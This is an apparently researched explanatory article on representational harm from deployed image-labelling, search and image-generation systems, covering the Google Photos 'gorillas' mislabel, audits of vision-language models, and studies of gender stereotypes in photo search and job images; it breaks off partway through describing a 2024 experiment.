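# Representational harm that arises when people use deployed AI models, and the social conditions that reproduce it

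## What representational harm is and how it can arise after a model is released

Representational harm is damage to the way people see, describe or value a social group. Artificial intelligence researchers use the term for harm caused by systems that label, rank or generate words and pictures. For example, image-tagging software, which attaches descriptive words to photographs, might tag a picture of a religious group's wedding clothing as "costume". That tag is harmless on a snapshot from a Halloween party, but here it trivialises the group's traditions, as Katzman, Wang and colleagues point out in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023).

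The mistake with the wedding picture may come partly from the training data, the examples from which a system learns. In ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, about 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, cite a test in which a system trained on ImageNet did significantly worse at labelling pictures of, for example, a "bridegroom" when they came from countries such as India or Pakistan. More Indian weddings in the data would probably help. But a shortage of pictures cannot explain why the mistake is insulting. The reverse mistake, labelling a guest in a Halloween costume as a bridegroom, would hardly be insulting. The insult depends on who is in the picture, who looks at it, and what people already think of the group.

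Harms of this kind can therefore arise or grow worse after developers have finished a model. Once it is deployed, people outside the laboratory use it for their own purposes, interpret its output and act on it, in a society that already ranks some groups above others.

### Representation and allocation

The term "representational harm" began with *The Problem With Bias*, which Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach wrote for a 2017 conference of the Special Interest Group for Computing, Information and Society. *The Problem With Bias* distinguished representational harms from allocative harms, in which a system unfairly withholds a resource or an opportunity, such as a loan or a job.

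The same year, Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, brought the distinction to a much larger audience in *The Trouble with Bias*, a keynote at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Nearly 8,000 researchers attended the conference, according to Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience*. In the talk, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, Crawford said that a system does representational harm when it helps to keep some groups subordinate "along the lines of identity", whether or not anyone loses a resource.

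On a slide reproduced in the online chapter *Bias I*, Crawford described allocative harm as immediate, easily quantifiable, discrete and transactional, and representational harm as long term, difficult to formalize, diffuse and cultural. An investigator can count how many women and how many men were refused a mortgage, because each refusal has a date and an applicant. A slow change in what people expect of women can't be counted this way, because it has no specific date or applicant. This difference shaped later research. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), an earlier version of their paper, Suresh and Guttag observe that mathematical definitions of fairness typically concern classification and decisions, and so deal with allocative harm.

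A single output can cause both representational and allocative harm. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported that searches for first names common among Black Americans brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrest" than searches for names common among white Americans. An employer who looks up an applicant may see such an advertisement and hire somebody else, which is an allocative harm. Even if no employer does this, the advertisements still tie Black people to crime in the minds of those who see them, which is a representational harm. Crawford went further and described representation as the root of allocative harm, according to Packt Hub's notes on the talk. Sweeney's finding illustrates a plausible way for representation to affect decisions, but it doesn't establish Crawford's broader causal claim or show how often this happens.

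### The usual types

Most lists of representational harms include stereotyping, demeaning and erasure, and many add the denial of self-identification. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025), a guide for practitioners, lists exactly these four.

Stereotyping means spreading over-generalised beliefs about a group. For example, some image taggers have systematically labelled female doctors as nurses. Taggers can also stereotype people without making errors. Katzman and colleagues describe systems that tend to give men tags about their professions and women tags about their looks. Every tag may be correct, but the pattern still suggests that what matters about men is their work and what matters about women is their appearance. A stereotype can also be flattering. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) count the "model minority"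 myth as a stereotype because it also treats the members of a group as all alike and different from everybody else.

Demeaning a group means presenting its members as less worthy of respect, as the "costume" tag does. The tag "beautiful" can also demean a group if the software applies it to that group less often than to others.

Erasure is harder to spot because it often consists of something missing. An image tagger may have tags for Christian objects but none for a menorah. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) quotes a woman planning her own wedding who searched for "lesbian wedding" and kept seeing straight weddings. Accurate descriptions can also erase people's identities or actions by leaving them out. Katzman and colleagues imagine a photograph of suffragists marching that is tagged "people", "walking" and "street", with no indication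 that the women were campaigning for the vote.

A system denies people self-identification when it assigns them to a group without asking them. For example, software that infers gender from a face and offers only two answers will always misclassify non-binary people. Shelby and colleagues, who reviewed 172 papers and frameworks, count this denial as a representational harm. Katzman and colleagues instead treat it as a harm to the individual, because they take representational harm to affect the standing of a whole group and therefore all its members. In their view, a pattern of such misclassification can still harm the group, since a system that never tags anyone as non-binary erases non-binary people. The distinction matters in practice because a complaint from one misclassified person is evidence of the individual harm but only weak evidence of the collective one.

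Definitions of representational harm are broadly the same for language models. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes negative or skewed representations of social groups, and adds cultural misrepresentation and "essentialist" language, which treats a group's supposed traits as fixed by nature.

Remedies for one type of harm can make another worse. If a developer deletes every tag for religious dress, the software can no longer insult a bride by applying the wrong one, but it also can't identify her religious dress correctly. Katzman and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on where people will use the system. Developers of a tagger for a social media platform might delete the risky tags, while developers who use the same model to describe photographs to blind people might decide that silence is worse than an occasional mistake.

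### Where harm enters a system

Suresh and Guttag follow a machine-learning system from data collection through training and testing to deployment, and identify seven points where harm can arise. They call all seven "bias", though only some concern the data.

| Source of harm | What goes wrong | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but the world they record is unequal | Deliberate over- or under-sampling; more of the same data will probably not help |
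| Representation bias | The sample holds too few examples of some people | More data about them, if the measurements are sound |
| Measurement bias | The data record a poor stand-in for the real thing, such as arrests for crimes | Better measurement or labelling |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same signs mean different things | A model that allows for the differences |
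| Learning bias | The training method favours common cases over rare ones | A different training objective; sometimes more even data |
| Evaluation bias | The test data do not represent the people or things the system will have to judge once it is in use | Better test data, and separate results for each group |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for a purpose it was not built for, or misjudge its outputs | Interfaces that help people weigh the output against other information |

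Their formal version of the scheme makes the difference between data and use precise. A sampling function *s* draws some people from a population. Two further functions, *r* and *t*, turn the real characteristics and outcomes of those people into recorded ones. Training on these records produces a model *f*. When the model meets a new case *x*, a last function *h* combines its output with outside circumstances *z* and yields what happens in the world, *d*:

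*d* = *h*(*f*(*x*), *z*)

Collecting more data changes *s*, and through it the model *f*. It doesn't change *h*, because *h* stands for the judges, employers or ordinary viewers who receive the output and for the institutions around them. Suresh and Guttag use *d* for decisions. For representational harm, *d* can be read as what a viewer comes to believe about a group.

A criminal case in Wisconsin, which *Bias I* retells from a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, shows how much *h* can matter. Courts used a program named COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant was to offend again. Judge James Babler had sentenced a defendant named Zilly to two years in prison. Tim Brennan, who founded the company behind COMPAS, then testified that the software was not meant for sentencing. The judge cut the term to 18 months and said it would probably have been that without the score.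 The harm here was allocative, and COMPAS also had faults in its data, since it relied on arrests in a country that polices minority neighbourhoods more heavily. But no one had retrained the model before the judge cut the term, so the extra six months came from the use of the score.

The idea that a finished system can become biased in use is much older than today's models. *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, distinguishes bias that already exists in society, bias that comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias, which appears only when real people use a finished system. The users may differ from the people the designers had in mind, or knowledge and values may have changed since the design was completed. In one of the paper's examples, a cash machine with written instructions is installed in a neighbourhood where most people cannot read, though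 the same machine worked well elsewhere.

Emergent bias overlaps with Suresh and Guttag's deployment bias but is broader. Deployment bias requires that a system be used for something other than its intended purpose. That concept fits a risk score for courts better than a general-purpose chatbot, because the chatbot's developers expect people to use it for almost anything and it is often hard to name a use they didn't intend. Friedman and Nissenbaum's emergent bias requires only a poor fit between a system and a group of users.

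### Output, effect and the balanced-data test

Corvi and colleagues object that researchers use "harm" sometimes for what a system does and sometimes for the consequences, which causes a good deal of confusion. Their own account, which borrows from a philosophical theory of speech as a form of action, separates a system's output, such as a tag, an advertisement or a paragraph, from its effect on people, such as distressing someone or changing what onlookers think of a group. Sweeney could count the advertisements, but a researcher would have had to study employers to learn how those advertisements affected job applicants.

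The effect of a model's output depends on social conditions. History and inequalities give the output its meaning, while norms, laws and company policies determine who sees it and what they may do with it. A model's developers control few of these conditions.

Asking whether a harm would remain if the training data were perfectly balanced helps separate harms that better data could fix from those it could not. We call this the balanced-data test. "Perfectly balanced" here means even in content and fair in labels, as well as equal in numbers. A dataset with as many women as men can still show the women mostly in kitchens, or include ratings from managers who mark women down.

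It is also unclear what counts as balanced. Suresh and Guttag note that women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018, and ask whether an image search for "CEO" should reflect that figure. Results that did would be accurate but would repeat the world's inequality, while results with equal numbers of women and men would depict a world that does not exist. Crawford raised the same difficulty in the keynote by asking "whose idea of neutrality is at work". The test is whether some harm would remain under any kind of balance, so it does not settle which kind is right.

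A more serious objection is that data and use cannot be separated. The data record the same society in which people later use the model. Word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers, reflect the prejudices of the decade their source texts come from. Use also produces new data. If a company monitors one group of factory workers more closely than the rest, it will find more errors among them, and may take that as a reason to monitor them more closely still. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to a software toolkit for assessing fairness, defines unfairness by its impact on people, not by its cause, because social causes, data and system design "often exacerbate one another".

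The objection is right about causes, and few real cases will be pure examples of either kind. The test still holds because it concerns remedies. Suresh and Guttag describe two colleagues with what looks like the same problem. One colleague's model for detecting heart attacks misses too many in women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. The other's model for choosing laboratory technicians from their résumés rates women as less suitable. He adds many more women to the data and nothing changes, because the model is learning from prejudiced human ratings. Both datasets came out of an unequal society, but knowing that would not have told either colleague how to fix the model.

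Fairer ratings might have fixed the second project, so its problem was still in the data, though not in the number of examples. In the case of the wedding photograph, balanced data would help by making the "costume" mistake rarer, but every tagging system makes some mistakes, and this one would be just as insulting when it recurred. To reduce that remaining harm, a company would have to change something other than the data, such as which tags its software may display or how quickly people can have a bad one removed.

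## Photo labels: the same error harms people differently

On June 28, 2015, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in New York, found that Google Photos had put selfies of him and a Black friend in an album headed "Gorillas". Google had released the app a month earlier, and its software sorted users' pictures into albums according to what it detected in them. WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) recounts that the software had correctly recognised his brother's graduation. In a screenshot that Alciné posted on Twitter, the albums headed "airplanes", "skyscrapers", "bikes" and "cars" also seemed to hold the right pictures, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*.

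Yonatan Zunger, a Google executive, replied about two hours later and asked to examine the data in Alciné's account. Google told the BBC that it was "appalled and genuinely sorry". The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* reports that Zunger promised work on two longer-term fixes: better recognition of dark-skinned faces, and more care about which words the software applies to photos of people. The first would require improving the model, while the second could be done by changing only what the app displayed.

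Alciné wanted to know what pictures Google had trained the software on. Google said it had not included enough photos of Black people, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). That may well explain the error, but not why it was so much worse than others.

### Why this label was different

Google's software had confused species before. In May 2015 the app tagged dogs as horses, and Zunger said that Google once had a problem with software tagging people of all races as dogs. Tagging a dog as a horse insults nobody. As Katzman and colleagues point out, the harm comes from applying the tag "gorillas" to a picture of two Black friends, though there is nothing wrong with either the tag or the picture alone.

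The pairing is harmful because of its history. Wulf Hund and Charles Mills, writing in The Conversation, trace the comparison of Africans with apes through several centuries of European writing. They think it persisted mainly because of slavery, which on that scale required a systematic case that Black people were less than human. In 1854 Josiah Nott and George Gliddon published *Types of Mankind*, then the leading American text on racial differences, with illustrations that compared Black people to chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. Films and comic strips later spread the idea to people who would never have read such a book, and spectators still throw bananas at Black athletes.

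The comparison also still appears in politics. In February 2026 President Trump posted a video clip that showed the faces of Barack and Michelle Obama on apes. The White House at first defended the clip as part of a meme that portrayed Democrats as characters from *The Lion King*, but the clip was later deleted. According to WYSU's *Trump refuses to apologize after posting racist meme of the Obamas* (2026), the longer video did show other Democrats as animals, but critics such as Tim Scott, a Black Republican senator, called the clip racist. Comparing people to animals can mean something different for one group even when everyone is shown that way.

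Books like *Types of Mankind* have largely disappeared, but psychologists still find traces of the idea in people who might never voice it. In the laboratory experiments of *Not yet human* (2008), US citizens implicitly associated Black people with apes. The association affected what participants saw and paid attention to, and made them more willing to endorse violence against Black suspects. In two studies with 16,518 participants, *All Human Groups Are Human, but Some Groups Are More Human* (Morehouse, Maddox and Banaji, 2021) found that white Americans associated "human" with their own group more than with other groups. Participants who were not white associated "human" more equally with their own group and with white people. None of these experiments tested whether a photo label strengthens the association, but they suggest that many people who see such a label already make the association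 it repeats.

### Removing the word

Google responded by stopping the app from using the label at all, The Star's *Google fixed 'racist algorithm' by blocking gorillas from image recognition* (2018) reported. The block was still in place five years later, in May 2023, when the New York Times searched 44 images in Google Photos. The app found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, though some of the pictures showed primates. Apple's photo software also missed most primates. It returned results for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in a photo, as in a picture of Gorilla Tape. A Google spokesman told the newspaper that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm", PetaPixel reports.

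The test results may not apply to the current app. By July 2026, people who had opted into Ask Photos, a search feature that uses Google's Gemini model, could switch between its results and classic search (Mangalam, 2026, *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search*).

The block made sense as a stopgap, because few people need to search their photos for gorillas and even one repeat of the error would have been serious. But it covered only certain words in one product. In 2021 Facebook apologised after its software offered people who had watched a video of Black men the option to "keep seeing videos about Primates" (Michigan Public, 2021).

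Broader labels can convey the same insult. A Berlin lawyer told the research group AlgorithmWatch that his iPhone had filed pictures of Black people under "Animal". Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes how AlgorithmWatch then tested two versions of a cartoon, one with darker-skinned characters. Apple's software labelled both versions "People" but only the darker one "Animals". Google Vision, an online labelling service, labelled only the darker one "Mammal". That label is true of every human, but it was demeaning because the software did not apply it to the lighter-skinned characters. A white colleague of Kayser-Bril's said that her phone had once filed pictures of her own children under "Animal". She might have found the error funny, but a Black parent would have had good reason to find it demeaning.

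### Whether better models solve the problem

Researchers have since measured how often newer models make this kind of mistake, with very different results. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, matches pictures to whichever descriptions a user supplies. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) tested it on photographs of faces, using labels that included races and genders, crime-related words, and "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan". CLIP assigned one of the four non-human labels to 4.9% of all the faces, about 14% of Black faces, and below 8% of faces in every other group.

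The same audit found that the choice of labels greatly affected the results. People under 20 were the most likely to receive a non-human or criminal label. When the researchers added "child" to the list, without retraining the model or showing it new pictures, far fewer of them received those labels.

*DataComp* (2023) repeated the test on newer models and found that they gave human faces a non-human label at most 0.1% of the time for any group. In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) found much higher rates of harmful labels. They showed several models faces cropped from videos and offered about a thousand object names as labels, plus "people" and "face". They counted a result as harmful if most of a model's top five labels were on a list of apes, monkeys, pigs and cockroaches. On average, this happened for 72.9% of people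 with the darkest skin and 21.6% of those with the lightest. BLIP-2, which beats CLIP on standard benchmarks, had lower rates (44.5% and 6.7%) but a wider relative gap.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often a phone would give its owner an offensive label. At least three of the five labels had to be something other than "people" or "face", which left few ways to label a person properly. The difference in percentages between skin tones is more informative, because the models chose from the same list of labels for everyone in the videos.

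Training data are part of the problem. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) found hateful images with "gorilla" in their captions in LAION, a huge collection of pictures and text from the web. Cleaner and more balanced data should make the error rarer, and the *DataComp* result suggests it can become very rare. But as with the wedding photograph, some harm would remain under the balanced-data test. Even if the few remaining mistakes were equally common for every race, they would harm Black users more, because a label that white users would find silly repeats a very old insult against Black people.

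### Asking people which errors are harmful

The harm in the Google Photos case was obvious as soon as Alciné posted his screenshot. Other harmful pairings are harder to predict, and Katzman and colleagues doubt that anyone could list them all in advance. Machine-learning researchers have often relied on their own intuitions about which errors are stereotypes. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (2024), Wang, Bai and colleagues instead asked members of the public, in a series of studies about gender and everyday objects in photo search.

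Suppose someone searches their photos for "oven" and gets a picture of a woman with no oven in it. Wang and colleagues call this a stereotype-reinforcing error, because it fits the idea that women belong in the kitchen. The same mistake with a picture of a man is stereotype-violating. Wrongly labeling a picture "bowl" is neutral, because people don't associate bowls with either gender.

They also separate two kinds of harm. Experiential harm is a bad feeling, such as shame or distress, that a person reports on seeing the error. Pragmatic harm is a measurable change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group. An error could cause either harm without the other. For example, it could change how people treat a woman who never sees it.

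In Study 1, 80 people in the United States were shown objects from the 80 kinds labelled in COCO, a standard collection of photographs. For each object they saw, they said whether Americans in general associate it with men, with women or with neither. For 13 of the objects, more than half of the people asked reported a gender stereotype. For example, 21 of 23 people said handbags are associated with women, and 14 of 18 said trucks are associated with men. Nobody reported a gender stereotype for 18 other objects, including carrots and traffic lights.

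Some of those answers contradict earlier research. A well-known 2017 paper treated a model's errors as a sign of stereotyping when it wrongly detected forks and spoons in pictures of women, or keyboards in pictures of men. In Study 1, nobody considered spoons or keyboards gendered, and one person in 26 linked forks to women. Participants also disagreed about some objects that passed the threshold. Only 12 of 23 people linked ovens to women, yet participants rated this association the most harmful of the qualifying associations with women.

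**Study 2** looked at the explanations the same people gave. The most common reason for calling something a stereotype, at 45%, was that it described what people see, for example that women often carry handbags. Another 22% mentioned a job or role, such as cooking. People sometimes agreed on a stereotype for different reasons. Some connected cats with women because of the phrase "cat lady", others because men call women "kitten" or "cougar", and others because they thought of cats as feminine animals.

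When participants explained why a stereotype was harmful, 40% of the usable answers said that it shut people out of something. One participant said that associating dining tables with women made others look down on a man who cooks dinner, so a stereotype about women can also restrict men. A further 26% said that the stereotype created expectations about what people must do. Among participants who specified a harmed group, women named women 79% of the time and men named women 67% of the time, but with so few answers this difference could be due to chance.

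### What changed after people saw the errors

**Study 3a** tested for pragmatic harm. Wang and colleagues showed 600 people a page of search results and asked them to imagine that it came from their own phone. In the oven version, five of the eight pictures contained an oven and three were mistakes. The mistakes showed women for one group and men for another. A third group saw the same pictures as the first, but with the search word "bowl". All five correct pictures contained both an oven and a bowl, so any difference between the first and third groups would come from the search word. Other participants saw a version about hair dryers, with toothbrushes as the neutral object.

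Participants described the page in a few sentences and later answered questions about who uses ovens, who tends to be a homemaker, how warm and competent women are, and how they felt about women. They also wrote tags and captions for new pictures, which was a realistic test of behaviour because companies often hire online workers like them to label training data. If biased results had made their labels more biased, those labels could have been used to train the next model.

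The researchers found no statistically significant change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. This is good evidence against a large, immediate effect from this kind of error, but much weaker evidence against a small or gradual one. Each version of the page reached only about 100 people, who looked at three mistakes on a stranger's invented phone, twice, within about ten minutes. Real users may see such errors for years, alongside advertisements, films and relatives that repeat the same idea. Wang and colleagues think the effects are probably too diffuse and slow for a survey to detect, and recommend long-term studies. Their explanation is reasonable, but we would expect the same result if the errors had no effect. Experiments with pictures of occupations, however, have found small changes in belief.

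Study 3b found clearer evidence of experiential harm. A hundred people rated how personally harmful they found different errors, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). This time the objects included two associated with men, baseball gloves and neckties. Women rated stereotype-reinforcing errors 1.06 points more harmful than neutral ones (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.47). Men rated them 0.18 points more harmful, a difference that could be due to chance.

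One point on a ten-point scale is a modest difference. The question also used the word "harmful" and put different errors side by side, which may have led people to notice a contrast they would have missed on their own phones. Wang and colleagues compare the experience to reading about such errors in the news. That seems fair, and it means the ratings measure what people think of an error once someone has drawn attention to it.

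Study 4 repeated the test with more objects and more precise questions. A new group of 120 participants judged the 600 kinds of object in a larger collection, OpenImages. For 249 of these, more than half of the people asked said the object was a stereotype. Then 300 other participants rated how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed they felt about errors involving 60 of the objects. Errors that reinforced stereotypes again scored worse than neutral ones, by 0.67 points among women and 0.33 among men.

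Men and women reacted differently to errors that violated stereotypes. Women rated these 0.25 points less upsetting than errors that reinforced stereotypes, while men rated them 0.34 points more upsetting. The difference among men came almost entirely from wearable items, most of which were women's, such as lipstick and necklaces. For these items, the reported coefficients imply that men rated violating errors nearly a full point more upsetting than reinforcing ones, and women about 0.2 points more. For non-wearable objects such as trucks and wine glasses, men rated both kinds of error about equally upsetting. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the main result, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it heavily.

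### Equal error rates, unequal harm

These findings create a problem for parity checks, a common way of testing whether software is fair. A parity check compares error rates between groups and passes the software if the rates are about the same. For example, a photo labeller tested on 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 pictures of men, none of which contains an oven, would pass if it wrongly reported an oven in 30 pictures from each group.

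false-positive rate for women = 30 / 1,000 = 3%

false-positive rate for men = 30 / 1,000 = 3%

The difference in error rates is zero, so the labeller passes. But in Study 3b, women rated stereotype-reinforcing errors 0.73 points more harmful than stereotype-violating ones. If that average holds for ovens, and one woman rates all 60 mistakes, the 30 mistakes on women will add up to about 22 more points of reported harm than the 30 on men (30 × 0.73). The sum is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether thirty small annoyances equal a few large ones. Balancing the training data would not remove the difference in harm, because the error rates are already equal.

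Measures of "bias amplification", another popular check, can make matters worse. They identify which gender an object appears with more often in the training data, and penalise a model for exaggerating that pattern. In COCO, one such measure links ovens, wine glasses and potted plants to men, whereas the participants in Study 1 associated all three with women. A developer who corrected for the measured bias could end up with a model that more often labels nonexistent ovens in pictures of women, the kind of error that women found more harmful. In OpenImages, the measure matched participants' views on which gender an object is stereotypically associated with for 141 of 249 objects (57%), not much better than chance.

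Developers can also require more certainty before the software uses a risky word. Kayser-Bril recounts that Google did this for "gun" after AlgorithmWatch showed that Google Vision gave that label to a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, but called the object a "tool" when a light overlay covered the skin. A higher threshold reduces false alarms for everyone but misses some real guns. Wang and colleagues consider it insufficient because it doesn't account for whose picture gets the wrong label. As a starting point, they suggest weighting errors differently, so that wrongly applying "oven" to a picture of a woman would count for more than applying it to a picture of a man. Somebody would have to set those weights, and the ratings in Study 4 show how awkward that could be.

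### Should men's distress count?

If developers weight errors by how upset people say they are, they will work hard to avoid applying the label "lipstick" to pictures of men. Wang and colleagues think this would be a mistake. They suggest the men's reaction may reflect hostility to transgender people or "precarious manhood", the idea that men must keep proving their masculinity. In that case, they argue, designers should give the distress less weight. Software that took special care never to associate men with make-up would protect the same norm that leads people to punish men who wear it.

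The argument depends on why the men were upset, which the ratings don't measure. A man whose classmates bullied him for seeming effeminate might dislike the label because it reminds him of the bullying. A transgender man might object because it implies he is a woman. Designers shouldn't discount either reaction as prejudice. Women also found wearable violations slightly worse, which a threat to their own masculinity cannot explain, though disapproval of men in make-up might. It is also risky to let researchers dismiss what people report based on a guess about their motives, since others have long dismissed women's complaints this way.

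Katzman and colleagues count something as a representational harm only if it helps to keep a group in a subordinate position. By that definition, a person's distress at a label is real experiential harm, but it doesn't show that the label lowers their group's position. This applies to men distressed by a lipstick label and to women distressed by the oven label. Study 3a also found no sign that the oven label changed how participants saw women. The case for treating the oven error as more serious therefore rests mainly on the long history of confining women to housework, much as the case against the gorilla label rests on the history of slavery and race science.

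A designer who accepts this could give extra weight to errors that repeat such a history and still take men's complaints seriously, for instance by letting any user delete a label at once. It is harder to say how much extra weight to give them. Wang and colleagues recruited only people who identified as men or women, most of them white, and nearly all the people in the search results for Study 3a were also white. Their results don't show how a Black woman would rate an oven label, or how anyone would rate the label that Alciné found.

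## Pictures of jobs in search engines and image generators

In July 2013, women accounted for only 11% of Google's top 100 pictures for "CEO", although they made up 27% of chief executives in the United States. Langston (2015) reported the two figures in an article about a new study of image search, and the University of Washington (2015) gave the date of the searches. (The figure of 5% mentioned earlier covered only Fortune 500 companies.)

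A photo of a male CEO labelled "CEO" is accurate, so any harm must come from the proportion of men across the pictures. Researchers worry that such pictures feed a loop in which outputs change people's choices and those choices shape later outputs. When men hold most of the jobs in a field, most photographs of it show men, and search engines and image generators return similar pictures. People who see them may come to think of the work as men's work, and employers may hire accordingly, which would keep both the field and later photographs of it mostly male. Wang and colleagues found no change in beliefs after people saw mislabelled ovens and hair dryers, so the claim that pictures change beliefs needs its own evidence.

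### From unequal jobs to unequal pictures

The CEO figures come from *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015), which compared the top 100 Google pictures for each of 45 occupations with employment figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Three online workers labelled the gender of the people in each picture. The gender balance in the pictures was fairly close to that of the actual workforce. But for a job that women and men hold in equal numbers, the researchers' statistical model predicted that women would appear in about 45% of the pictures (95% confidence interval 38.9% to 48.2%).

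The results also seemed to exaggerate whichever gender dominated a job, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). The two tendencies add up in jobs held mostly by men, which fits the CEO result, and roughly cancel out in jobs held mostly by women.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, found a similar tilt in a much larger study. They collected 349,500 Google pictures for 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "neighbour", and hired 6,392 people to label the faces. They placed each category on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). The 685 occupations that they could match to US employment data averaged 0.08 in the workforce and 0.15 in the pictures, or about 54% and 57.5% male.

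In news text, the same occupations showed no overall lean towards either gender. One likely reason is that writers can leave gender out. The sentence "The doctor administered the test" doesn't reveal the doctor's gender, but a photograph of the doctor nearly always gives an impression of it. But the comparison with text is harder to interpret than the one with the workforce, because the text scores measure how closely words are associated, not how many women and men appear.

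Pictures could show equal numbers of men and women and still portray them differently. Kay and colleagues noticed that pictures of female construction workers tended to be sexualised caricatures, often of women who almost certainly did not do the job. They called this the "sexy construction worker problem". Across occupations, online workers rated people as less professional, competent and trustworthy when their gender was less common in the job. This may reflect worse pictures or the raters' own stereotypes, and the ratings are not enough to separate the two.

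Women in online pictures also tend to look younger than men. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found this across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. A collection with as many women as men could therefore still show mostly senior men and junior women. The researchers analysed 1.4 million images and videos and nine language models, according to Walsh, who described the research for the University of California.

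The link between inequality and pictures also appears across countries. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for "person" in each country's main language, using a service that made the search appear to come from that country. They compared the results with a World Economic Forum index of gender inequality in work, education, health and politics. Across 37 countries, men made up a larger share of the pictures where inequality was greater. A second round in 52 countries three months later gave much the same result, with inequality accounting for about a quarter of the variation between countries (a standardised coefficient of 0.50).

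That is a strong relationship for such a broad index. It doesn't show that inequality caused the imbalance, because unequal countries differ from equal ones in many other ways, including how much local material their websites contain. The scores were also fairly noisy, with a correlation of 0.60 between the first and second rounds among the 30 countries that appeared in both.

### What searchers come to believe

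Kay and colleagues tested whether search results change what people think about jobs. They asked people in the United States what percentage of workers in various occupations were women, and found that most had a good idea of the real figures. Two weeks later, they showed the same people a page of eight pictures for each job, with the mix of women and men altered, and asked them to guess again. On average, the pictures determined about 7% of the new guess, and the person's original opinion mattered far more.

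If that 7% works like a weight in an average, replacing a page that shows two women with one that shows six would raise someone's estimate by about 3.5 percentage points. That is a small change, but from a single page. Kay and colleagues measured only the immediate change, and suggest that such changes could build up over years of searching, as they do with television according to one theory.

Guilbeault and colleagues ran a larger experiment, which 423 people from a nationally representative US sample completed. Some used Google to find pictures of 22 jobs in science, technology and the arts. Others looked for news text about such jobs, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, everyone rated which gender they associated with a job.

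People who had searched for pictures reported stronger associations between jobs and gender than people in either of the other groups, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was much larger for a few jobs. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 among people who had read text and −0.62 among people who had searched for pictures, where −1 means entirely female. Pictures seemed to affect ratings more than text did, even when both revealed a gender. People who uploaded a picture of a woman or a man gave ratings with an average strength of 0.41, compared with 0.35 for people who uploaded a text that mentioned a woman or a man.

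These ratings measure how strongly people link a job with either gender, so a higher score isn't always less accurate. Someone who concludes from the pictures that most models are women may now have a more accurate view of the profession. The pictures are more worrying for jobs where they exaggerate the real imbalance, as they did for chief executives.

The participants also took an implicit association test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. Someone who sorts faster when "men" and "science" share a key than when "women" and "science" do presumably associates science more with men, whether or not they would say so. People who had searched for pictures scored 0.11 higher than the control group, and their scores were still higher three days later. But the difference between the picture and text groups could be due to chance, and Guilbeault and colleagues call their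 implicit results only suggestive.

The largest effects by far were for jobs that people knew almost nothing about. Vlasceanu and Amodio showed 130 Americans mocked-up search results for chandlers (who make candles), drapers (who sell cloth), perukers (who make wigs) and lapidaries (who cut gems). Men made up 90% of the people pictured for some of the jobs and half for others. Before seeing any pictures, participants mostly guessed that a man would do each job. They named a woman in 31% of answers after seeing the male-heavy results and in 58% after seeing the balanced ones.

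Participants then chose between a man and a woman for each job, based only on their photographs. They picked the woman about 25 percentage points more often after seeing balanced pages than after male-heavy ones (the published test statistics imply roughly 64% and 39%). A statistical analysis attributed about two thirds of this difference to participants' ideas of who typically does the job. In another experiment, with 128 people, participants also chose women more often after seeing pages with 70% women than after seeing pages with 90% men.

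This is a very large effect for one page of pictures, but unlike real employers, participants had no CVs to read, knew nothing about the trades and had nothing to lose from a bad choice. They also answered the same question about gender before and after seeing the pictures, so some of them probably guessed the purpose of the study. That might explain why balanced pages led them to prefer women, even though equal numbers of women and men give no reason to prefer either.

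### Two results about generated pictures

Image generators, which create pictures from written descriptions, can depict jobs less accurately than search engines do. In spring 2024, researchers asked Stable Diffusion, one of the most widely used generators, for 100 pictures of a software developer. Labelling software identified the developer as a woman in only 2% of them, although women make up about 20% of software developers in the United States.

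*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether such pictures change people's judgement. Of the 1,401 people in all its experiments, only 100 took part in the main experiment with Stable Diffusion. In each of 100 trials, participants saw six faces, one man and one woman from each of three groups (white, Black and Asian), and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager.

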